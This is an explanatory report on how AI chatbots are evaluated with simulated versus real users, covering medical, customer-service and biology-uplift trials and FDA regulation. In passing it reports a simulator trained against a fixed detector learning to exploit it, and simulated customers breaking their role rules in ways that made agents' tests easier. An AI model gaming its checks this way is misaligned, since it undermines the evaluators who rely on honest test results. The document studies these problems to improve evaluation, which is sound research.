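Researchers who worked on spoken-dialogue systems, such as telephone booking services, built simulators in which they could set how often errors occurred. Naous, Laban and colleagues describe the early designs in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). In simulators like that of Schatzmann and colleagues (2007), a program chose its next action based on a goal and an agenda of pending actions. Researchers could add an error model that corrupted the simulated user's words at a chosen rate, to imitate mistakes in speech recognition,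 and then raise the rate to see when the system began to fail.

An evaluator could treat omissions the same way, but would need more than an average rate. In the Chinese legal study described earlier, students from outside law included 68.1% of the decisive details. If a program included each detail independently at that rate, both details would appear in 0.681², or 46%, of messages, but they appeared in 56%. Some accounts were complete and others lacked a lot, so a program that treated each detail independently would produce too many half-complete ones.

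### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o playing every patient. They gave it the case, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and instructed it to use lay terms, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The team ran this ten times for each combination of case and chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

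| | Models alone | Simulated patients | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | below 44.2% |

The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the interaction gap for naming conditions and none of it for choosing a course of action. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that the models gave equally good advice on where to go whether they read the full case or talked to a patient.

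The simulated patients also varied too little. Ten runs of one model with one prompt are more like one patient repeated than ten different patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulated patients' scores also did not show which cases people would find difficult. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's scores on the ten cases from the simulated patients' scores. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so people did no better on the cases where simulated patients scored higher. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so a simulated score 30 points higher went with a human score only 6 to 10 points higher.

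The slopes for the course of action are weak partly because the simulated scores are all-or-nothing. If simulated scores are all 0% or 100% and human scores range from 20% to 70%, the slope cannot exceed 0.5 even when the simulated patients sort the cases perfectly. The near-zero slopes for conditions are stronger evidence of failure, although with only ten cases per line the margins of error are wide. The experiment also tested only one simulator and one prompt. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge, and a newer model would have more of it.

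### Customer service with 451 people and 31 simulators

In the largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used 165 shopping and air travel tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. In each task, a customer asks an agent to do something, such as return an order or change a flight, and a program checks the result. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The customer was either one of 451 people in the United States, playing a role from written instructions, or one of 31 language models with the same task.

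The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. Their messages suggest why:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
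| Proposes a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed only the name and ZIP code, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, in the same role, replied in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give more details than people did at the start of a conversation, and were less likely to complain when something went wrong.

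Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and signs of frustration or a change of plan. Each behaviour score is an average over several measures, and for each measure:

Similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller value) ÷ (the sum of both values)

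For polite expressions, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds. It groups the tasks by difficulty and uses a calibration error, where lower is better:

Calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group × |success with the simulator − success with people|)

The sixth score compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent after a conversation. Models rated the experience higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent seemed, for instance, were too high by 55% of the scale.

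When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and its greatest weakness was communication style (45.1, versus 87.4 for people). More capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index averages six scores, so a model can rank low overall and still do well on the score an evaluator needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest index scores, 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index but had a calibration error of 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore better for predicting how often an agent will succeed, even though it wrote less like a customer.

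The figure for people may be too high, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. This screening removed careless participants but may also have removed some confused customers. The definition of success is also a problem, because participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

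### Errors in both directions, and for some people more than others

Simulators do not always make an agent look better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

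They then chose 18 tasks for a comparison with people. GPT-4o had played both roles five times on each task, and the researchers took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The two averages were close because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, but the average error across the six levels was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

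Chance explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Seshadri and colleagues chose these tasks because the agent had failed them five times, so new runs with the same simulator would probably also have scored above 0%.

The simulator matched some groups of people better than others. Its average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and its error for younger adults in India was 18.9 points. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the white speakers and 39.4% of the Black speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference in success between these two groups was 19 points, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age range took part. Testing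 with a single simulated customer would not have shown these differences.

Simulation could also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. The simulated conversations contained fewer of the customer mistakes that an agent serving the public needs to cope with.

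### Why instructions are not enough

Developers can tell a simulator to write briefly, leave things out and lose patience. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, using a persona prompt based on the differences they had found between simulated and real users. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer although the prompt had asked for frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A better prompt might have worked, but correcting one behaviour can make another less realistic.

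*AutoSim* (2026) found similar limits in simulated searches. The default simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be brief and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. Fine-tuning the model worked better.

Limiting a simulated user's knowledge to that of an untrained person may be harder than matching the person's style. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared people's next messages in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, with simulated ones. The main GPT simulator reacted far less than people did when the assistant disagreed with the user. Whether it disputed a reply depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.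 Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. A prompt that limited the simulator's knowledge restored some sensitivity to disagreement but did not stop it from checking facts.

If a simulated patient corrects a mistaken belief, such as that it has food poisoning, using medical knowledge that the real person would lack, the chatbot will look safer than it is.

### Training a model on what people wrote

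Training on human conversations addresses some of these problems. For *ChatBench*, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the conversations from their own experiment. The simulator had to write the user's first message, and then, at each later point, either write another message or choose a final answer. It therefore learned from people's wrong answers as well as their wording. The team trained it on 237 questions and tested it on the other 159, with ten simulated conversations per question and chatbot. These are the correlations with real users' accuracy on each question:

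| Method of prediction | GPT-4o as chatbot | Llama-3.1-8b as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering in free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted people's results less well than the chatbot's score without a user did. It rarely reproduced human mistakes and so greatly overestimated accuracy. Training raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points and reduced the average error from 19 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 for Llama. For Llama, however, the trained simulator's results correlated only slightly better with people's results than the chatbot's score without a user did, and that score needs no training data.

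The test questions came from the same subjects as the training questions, and the same two chatbots answered them. A developer would want the simulator to predict results for a new chatbot, or for a subject without thousands of human conversations to learn from, but this experiment does not show that it could.

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on a more general source, 343,951 WildChat conversations, with the roles reversed so that the model learned to write the person's messages. One of their tests shows why an ordinary assistant is a poor starting point. A simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it did not know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer about 61% of the time, compared with about 6% for UserLM-8b.

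On a set of coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they did not compare it with results from human users on these tasks. UserLM-8b also left out more of the required information than GPT-4o did and often added requirements that weren't part of the task. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from UserLM-8b describing the tasks incorrectly.

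Zhou and colleagues' results support this concern. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators they tested than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following detailed instructions.

UserLM-8b did much better in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), which sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters of similar user behaviour and measured how far the two distributions differed. On writing tasks, UserLM-8b was the closest to real users of 24 simulators, though the real conversations came from WildChat, which it was trained on. HumanLM-opinion, another trained simulator, was almost level with the best on coding tasks, yet it scored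 only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Mehri and colleagues gave each simulator a general goal, whereas a τ-bench customer must keep to specific orders, names and preferences. A simulator that behaves realistically in open conversation may be unsuitable for a task with precise facts.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained the newest version, UserLM-2.0, with rewards both for conveying the task and for fooling a classifier built to detect simulated users. They kept retraining the classifier because the simulator soon learned to exploit a fixed one. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time,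 compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The criteria do not cover whether a simulated user makes mistakes where a person would.

### Keeping to a role is different from behaving like a person

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether simulators follow their instructions. It ran seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a model wrote criteria based on the customer's instructions, such as not inventing facts and not giving information before the agent asks. A conversation passed only if the simulator met every applicable criterion.

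The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken at least one rule. The most common violation was giving information too early. For example, one customer with a phone fault began by giving a name and number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Giving information early hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average, so the agent did less of the work the task was meant to test.

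These checks can detect a faulty test, but a simulator can score perfectly without resembling a person. Real customers often volunteer their names. In another conversation, a simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Jain and Sandhu rightly count this as a violation because the instructions forbid it, but a real phone owner could make the same mistake. An evaluator who wants such mistakes in a test has to write them into the instructions, then check that the simulator makes them when it should and not at other times.

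### Which claims simulation can support

Simulation is cheap. At the prices Jain and Sandhu report, the open model Gemma-31B can play the customer in all 375 tasks for less than $7, not counting the cost of the agent. The Oxford team paid its 1,298 participants about £2,900. A simulator can also repeat the same case with every new version of a chatbot, whereas a person who has seen the case before may remember the answer. It can send thousands of incomplete or misleading messages, including descriptions of emergencies, without putting anyone at risk.

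Simulated users are well suited to finding failures. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with a dangerous illness to rest at home, the conversation demonstrates a fault as long as a real patient could plausibly have written the same messages, even if the simulator isn't typical of patients. But when a simulator finds no failures, that is much weaker evidence that the chatbot works well with real people, because simulators are usually more cooperative and better informed than the people they replace.

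Simulation can also support a comparison between two chatbots if the difference is large and persists when the simulator changes. Differences of 9 or 15 points are too small, since changing the simulator alone produced gaps of that size. Agreement among several simulators adds limited support, because Mehri and colleagues found that most of them behave alike. Combining simulators with different habits came closer to matching real users, and would also make agreement more informative.

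Current simulators cannot establish an assisted score, or the interaction gap and uplift that depend on it. Their results are not a reliable upper or lower limit either, since the τ-bench agent mostly looked better with general-purpose simulators than with people, and worse with specialised ones. The results are particularly weak evidence of uptake. The Oxford simulation got people's final decisions badly wrong, and the *ChatBench* simulator improved only after training on people's choices.

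Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Evaluators can then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same.

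## What a test must show before its score supports a claim about ordinary use

Suppose a model scores 95% on a set of medical questions, and its developer claims that people who use it will be right 95% of the time. The claim depends on four premises that the score does not establish:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Test that would supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks resemble those people bring | The benchmark has the same kinds of problem in similar proportions | Sort a sample of real requests by type and reweight the score to match |
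| The inputs resemble what people write | The model does equally well on untrained people's descriptions | Have untrained people describe each problem, then give the model their version and the expert's |
| The answer format does not drive the score | The score stays the same when only the format changes | Ask the same questions with a letter answer, a prose answer and a chance to ask for more facts |
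| People recognise right answers and act on them | People's final decisions match the model's right answers | Record what people decide after using the model |

Developers already hold much of the evidence about tasks. OpenAI has said that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to Digital Health Insights. A developer could sort a sample of such requests by type and calculate:

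Reweighted score = Σ (share of requests of each type × score on that type)

In the Oxford trial, the models alone scored 94.9% on naming a condition and 56.3% on choosing a course of action. On a benchmark that tested only the first, they would score about 95%. If people asked both kinds of question equally often, the models would answer about 76% correctly, even if an expert wrote every question.

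In educational and psychological testing theory, construct underrepresentation means that a test misses part of what it should measure. Construct irrelevance means that it also measures something else, such as how well a model handles a particular answer format. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that irrelevance is hard to detect because it can raise or lower scores. In the triage experiments, letter answers raised the score on one asthma case and lowered it on another.

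Evidence for each premise is still not enough if it comes from studies that do not fit together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, expresses the problem as:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two steps in an argument, and Warr means that the evidence justifies a step well enough for its intended use. The formula means that justifying each step separately does not justify taking one after the other. The studies behind the two steps must also cover the same system, people, conditions, outcome and period, or someone must show that the differences do not matter. For example, one study might show that a model understands patients' messages, and another that doctors follow a different model's advice. A developer cannot conclude from these two studies that patients will benefit from either model.

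Reynolds cites legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because the tools looked up real documents before answering. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

If a trial measures the assisted score directly, the claim doesn't depend on this chain of premises, at least for the people and problems the trial covers. The benchmark score then helps explain the result but isn't needed to support the claim. Such evidence is uncommon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred measures and only 15% covered both.

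### Objections to asking for more than a benchmark

On one view, a capability is what a model can do at its best, and a benchmark measures that. The Oxford models' high scores on the full cases show a developer that the models contain enough knowledge about these conditions. A model-alone score is also the right kind of measure for a system that receives complete information and acts without a user. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue for much more testing with people but agree that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own.

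It is harder to say which capability the score measures. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which two hypotheses fit every case observed so far but predict different results for the next one. A perfect score on written cases is consistent with a model that can diagnose patients, but also with one that can diagnose only from a complete written case. More questions of the same kind cannot show which hypothesis is true.

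Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should work out how a capability ought to relate to other measurable things, then test whether the scores follow that pattern. For diagnosis, they might predict that models with higher exam scores also ask better follow-up questions. Without such evidence, a 95% score supports only the claim that the model can answer 95% of questions like those on the exam when an expert writes them. Jo and Wilson point out that AI systems can react strongly to small, harmless changes in the input, so even that claim needs testing with several wordings.

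Users may also learn to use a model more effectively, as the crowd workers with GPT-3 and the beginner programmers did. But the crowd workers could see the answer options, and the programmers could see which examples their code had failed. People asking about their own symptoms have neither advantage, and learning to describe a headache doesn't teach them which facts matter in an eviction.

To measure learning, researchers would need to bring the same people back over several weeks with new cases. They would also need to follow a control group over the same period, since people may get better at searching too. The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that people improve when they repeat similar tasks and quickly see what went wrong.

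There is better evidence that newer models can ask useful questions. Asking questions made the chatbots for Fitbit users more accurate, and it helped models from 2026 regain some of the performance they had lost when facts were missing from Chinese legal cases. An interaction gap measured in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of the gap for a current model.

But questions mainly affect whether the right answer appears, and much of the loss in the Oxford trial came later, when participants saw the right answer but did not use it. Good questions might also make the right answer easier to accept by ruling out others. Only a trial with people can show whether a newer model's questions have this effect.

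A model with access to records, photos or the device could do without some of the user's descriptions. Models solved more of the *τ²-Bench* tasks when they operated the simulated phone themselves. A chatbot could learn from a medical record that a vomiting patient takes insulin, but probably not that the patient skipped last night's injection.

A person may still have to act on the system's answer. The X-ray classifier worked directly from the image, but its predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. A score from testing the model alone can support a claim about ordinary use if the system obtains every relevant fact and carries out the decision itself. If it only obtains the facts, the developer still has to show that people use its answers.

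### A trial with untrained people

Researchers first have to decide who counts as untrained. In medicine, they could exclude people with clinical training and anyone who has learned to use the model for medical questions, but keep people who read slowly or rarely use a computer. They should apply these rules before assigning people to groups, rather than exclude people afterwards as the Chinese chatbot trial did.

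The trial could then compare four conditions on the same cases:

| Condition | Who describes the problem | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | An expert | The model |
| Reply to an expert's question | An expert | A participant who reads the model's reply |
| Ordinary use | A participant | The participant, after talking to the model |
| Control | Nobody, unless the participant looks for help | The participant, with their usual tools |

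The Oxford trial had all of these except the condition in which participants read a reply to an expert's question. Adding it would help separate the causes of the gap. Suppose the model alone scores 95%, people who read its replies to an expert's questions score 70%, and people in ordinary use score 45%. The first 25 points are lost because people fail to use right answers even when the question was complete, and the other 25 because they have to describe the problem and conduct the conversation themselves.

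People in the control group should be able to use whatever they normally would, including search engines with AI summaries, and the researchers should record what each person used. The model-alone test should run in the same weeks as the conversations, so that both use the same version of the model. Both should also have the same limits, so if participants may name only one illness, the model should be allowed only one.

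A written case gives participants phrases to copy. A recording of a patient talking would make them choose their own words, though they would still be role-playing. Researchers should keep full transcripts, which show whether the right answer ever appeared. They should also report results separately for groups they chose in advance, based on factors such as age, education, first language and experience with chatbots. An average can hide large differences between groups, such as those between speakers of different dialects in the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues.

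### How many people and how many cases

Suppose researchers expect 35% of the control group and 45% of chatbot users to get a case right. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, and they test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference if none exists. The number of independent responses needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

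With p₁ = 0.35 and p₂ = 0.45, this is 7.84 × 0.475 ÷ 0.01, or about 373. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,470.

Two answers from the same person are not fully independent, because someone who does well on one case tends to do well on the next. Researchers allow for this by multiplying n, the number of responses needed if all were independent, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With two answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 447 responses, from 224 people.

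Comparing groups of users takes many more responses. Suppose the researchers want to know whether the chatbot helps younger people 10 points more than older people, with equal numbers of both. The estimate for each age group uses only half the participants, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their uncertainty. The trial therefore needs about four times as many responses, or roughly 1,490 per group if the responses are independent.

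Recruiting more people does not solve the problem of having too few cases. Let k be the number of cases, N the total number of responses, s the standard deviation of the true scores between cases, and w the standard deviation of responses within a case. If the cases are a random sample of the problems people bring, the standard error of the average score is:

√(s² ÷ k + w² ÷ N)

Increasing N shrinks only the second term. These figures assume an average score of 35% and a standard deviation of 20 points between cases:

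| Cases | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 6,000 | 6.3 points |
| 60 | 600 | 3.1 points |

Collecting ten times as many responses barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 600 over 60 cases halves it. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points either side of the average even with unlimited participants.

The difficulty of the cases has less effect on a comparison between two groups, because both can work on the same cases and an unusually hard one lowers both scores. But the uplift from a chatbot may also vary between cases, for example if it helps a lot with gallstones and not at all with hay fever. If the uplift has a standard deviation of 15 points between cases, estimating the average uplift across other illnesses from ten cases gives a standard error of at least 4.7 points. This calculation assumes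 a random sample, so it understates the uncertainty if doctors chose the cases because they were common or easy to describe.

### How regulators test medical tests on untrained people

American regulators already require this kind of evidence for some medical tests. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, laboratories need a certificate to test human samples. A clinic with a "certificate of waiver" may run only simple tests with an insignificant risk of a wrong result. Tests that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared for home use qualify automatically. For other tests to qualify, the manufacturer must show that they are accurate when the intended users run them.

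FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) defines an untrained operator as someone with "limited or no training or hands-on experience in conducting laboratory testing". In the design FDA expects to suit most products, the manufacturer compares untrained operators' results with trained operators' results on the same test. The setting, patients and samples should be as close as possible to real use. The required level of agreement rises with the harm a wrong result could cause. A companion FDA guidance explains that studies for ordinary clearance often use trained operators, so a waiver needs evidence from the intended users.

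This is close to measuring an interaction gap, because the product stays the same and only the skill of the person supplying the input changes. FDA also recommends "flex studies", which push a test beyond its normal conditions. In one example, the instructions call for three drops of liquid. The manufacturer tries one to six drops and finds that fewer than two or more than five give wrong results. It then has to check that the device warns the operator when this happens. Where practicable, FDA prefers a device that gives no result under the wrong conditions.

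An evaluator could test a chatbot in a similar way, by removing facts from a patient's message one at a time until the advice becomes wrong. The chatbot should then ask for the missing fact, or at least warn that its advice depends on that fact. The guidance also advises against relying on user training alone to prevent harm, so it is hard to defend a risky product by arguing that users will learn.

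The comparison has limits, because a test strip accepts one kind of sample and gives a few possible results, while people can write anything to a chatbot. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of a representative sample.

### Whether regulators ask this of chatbots

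FDA is considering how to test medical devices that use generative AI, including chatbots. In September 2025 it asked for comments on measuring their performance in practice, including how people interact with them (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that suggests testing the finished product, not just the model inside it, through benchmarking and "clinical confirmation". FDA is considering clinical confirmation because benchmarks may miss problems with user interaction, workflow or particular groups of patients (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026).

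The fullest public summary of the FDA's discussion paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The suggested benchmarks cover follow-up questions, paraphrased inputs, long conversations, health literacy and dialect differences. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure. Products for patients may also fall into a higher risk category because patients are less likely to recognise a wrong answer, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also reports.

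The discussion paper describes five methods of clinical confirmation, which would provide different evidence about ordinary use:

| Method | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Running the product on past patients' real inputs | Whether it copes with what patients write |
| Running it alongside care with its output hidden | Whether it copes with current patients' inputs |
| Conversations with trained actors playing patients | Whether it asks for facts the actor holds back |
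| Clinicians' review of real cases | Whether clinicians agree with its advice |
| A prospective study | What patients decide after using it, if the study records this |

Only a prospective study could reliably measure whether patients use a chatbot's correct answers. Trained actors know which facts matter and follow a script, so their decisions would be little evidence of what an untrained person would do. The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study, so a chatbot could reach the public without anyone having tested whether patients use its correct answers.

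None of this is a requirement yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA asks how large the studies should be instead of proposing a number. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Formal policy could still be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which adds that FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices. A rule for devices might therefore not cover a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

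Britain has moved in the same direction. According to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a national commission recommended in September 2026 that the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, advise manufacturers on human factors in developing, designing and testing AI devices. Human factors means how people use a product and what mistakes they make. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Guidance on human factors could lead to trials with lay users, but the recommendation doesn't specify a control group or a minimum score.

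### People and AI as the unit of evaluation

Some researchers want AI evaluation to routinely include testing with people, not just for medical products that require it. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *UpBench* (2025) summarises the aim as measuring how much AI augments people and how well the two collaborate. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest using crowd workers, randomised trials and permanent leaderboards.

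*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) focuses on harms that develop over repeated use, such as manipulation or relying on a chatbot too much. A test of single answers cannot detect these harms, and even a large trial with one conversation per case would miss most of them. The paper calls for realistic situations, varied participants and measures of the effect on people.

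Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks also influence what developers build. A developer who competes on model-alone scores has little reason to make a model ask good questions or express doubt. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which maximizing an AI's accuracy on its own could make its users perform worse, because they had more trouble predicting when the AI would be wrong. Besides accuracy, they would measure time, mental effort, what users learn, whether users rely on the AI when they should, and how well they recover from misunderstandings.

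The obvious objection to testing with real participants is the cost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing every model with ordinary benchmarks, using simulated users while developing how it interacts with people, and saving trials with real participants for systems close to release. Shared platforms could spread the cost of recruitment. This division of work is sensible as long as developers don't skip the trial because a system did well with simulated users.

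A benchmark can include people without testing untrained users. *CentaurEval* (2025) gives programming tasks to software engineers, machine-learning engineers and data scientists. Averaged over the three professions, people solved about 19% of the tasks alone and 31% with AI, while the AI alone solved less than 1%. The uplift is about 12 points and the interaction gap is about −30, but *CentaurEval* uses tasks designed so that AI would fail without human help. The users were also experts who could judge the AI's work, so these results are weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot for help because they cannot do the task themselves.

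## What the gap means for safety claims

Developers make two kinds of safety claim about a model. One is that it will not harm the people who rely on it, and the other is that it will not help an unskilled person do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. If people get less out of a model than its score on expert-written questions suggests, that score will tend to understate the first risk and overstate the second.

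### Harm to the people who rely on a model

A test of only clear, complete questions leaves out users who describe a dangerous problem as a harmless one, like the vomiting patient who suspected food poisoning and did not mention a skipped insulin injection. But a large interaction gap does not prove that a model harms its users, because harm means leaving them worse off than they would have been without it. Uplift measures that difference, and in the Oxford trial it was not significantly different from zero for choosing a course of action.

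A chatbot can do harm even when its uplift is zero. Suppose 1,000 people have a symptom that needs emergency care, and 600 of them would go to hospital without a chatbot. With the chatbot, 100 of those 600 stay at home, and 100 of the other 400 decide to go. The uplift is zero, but the chatbot has put 100 people in danger. A trial that compares two separate groups cannot detect these changes. Asking people for a decision before and after the chat can reveal some of them. In *ChatBench*, 10% of the right answers people had reached alone became wrong after they used the chatbot.

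Rare harms are also hard to rule out. If researchers observe n independent conversations and find no serious harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. To support a claim that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 causes serious harm, they would need about 30,000 conversations with no cases. A rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 23,000 cases a week if each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health had one conversation a week.

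Developers therefore also test models on messages chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. The model has to detect signs that build up over the conversation. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than exam questions are, but when a user leaves out a fact, such as the skipped insulin injection, there may be no signs to detect.

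The card also reports results on difficult conversations modelled on real ones. OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The scores show whether a newer model handles such cases better, but they do not measure how often users come to harm.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps unskilled people do dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

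The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were switched off. Both groups had four hours of general training in using language models beforehand, so they were slightly better prepared than untrained users. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

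| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
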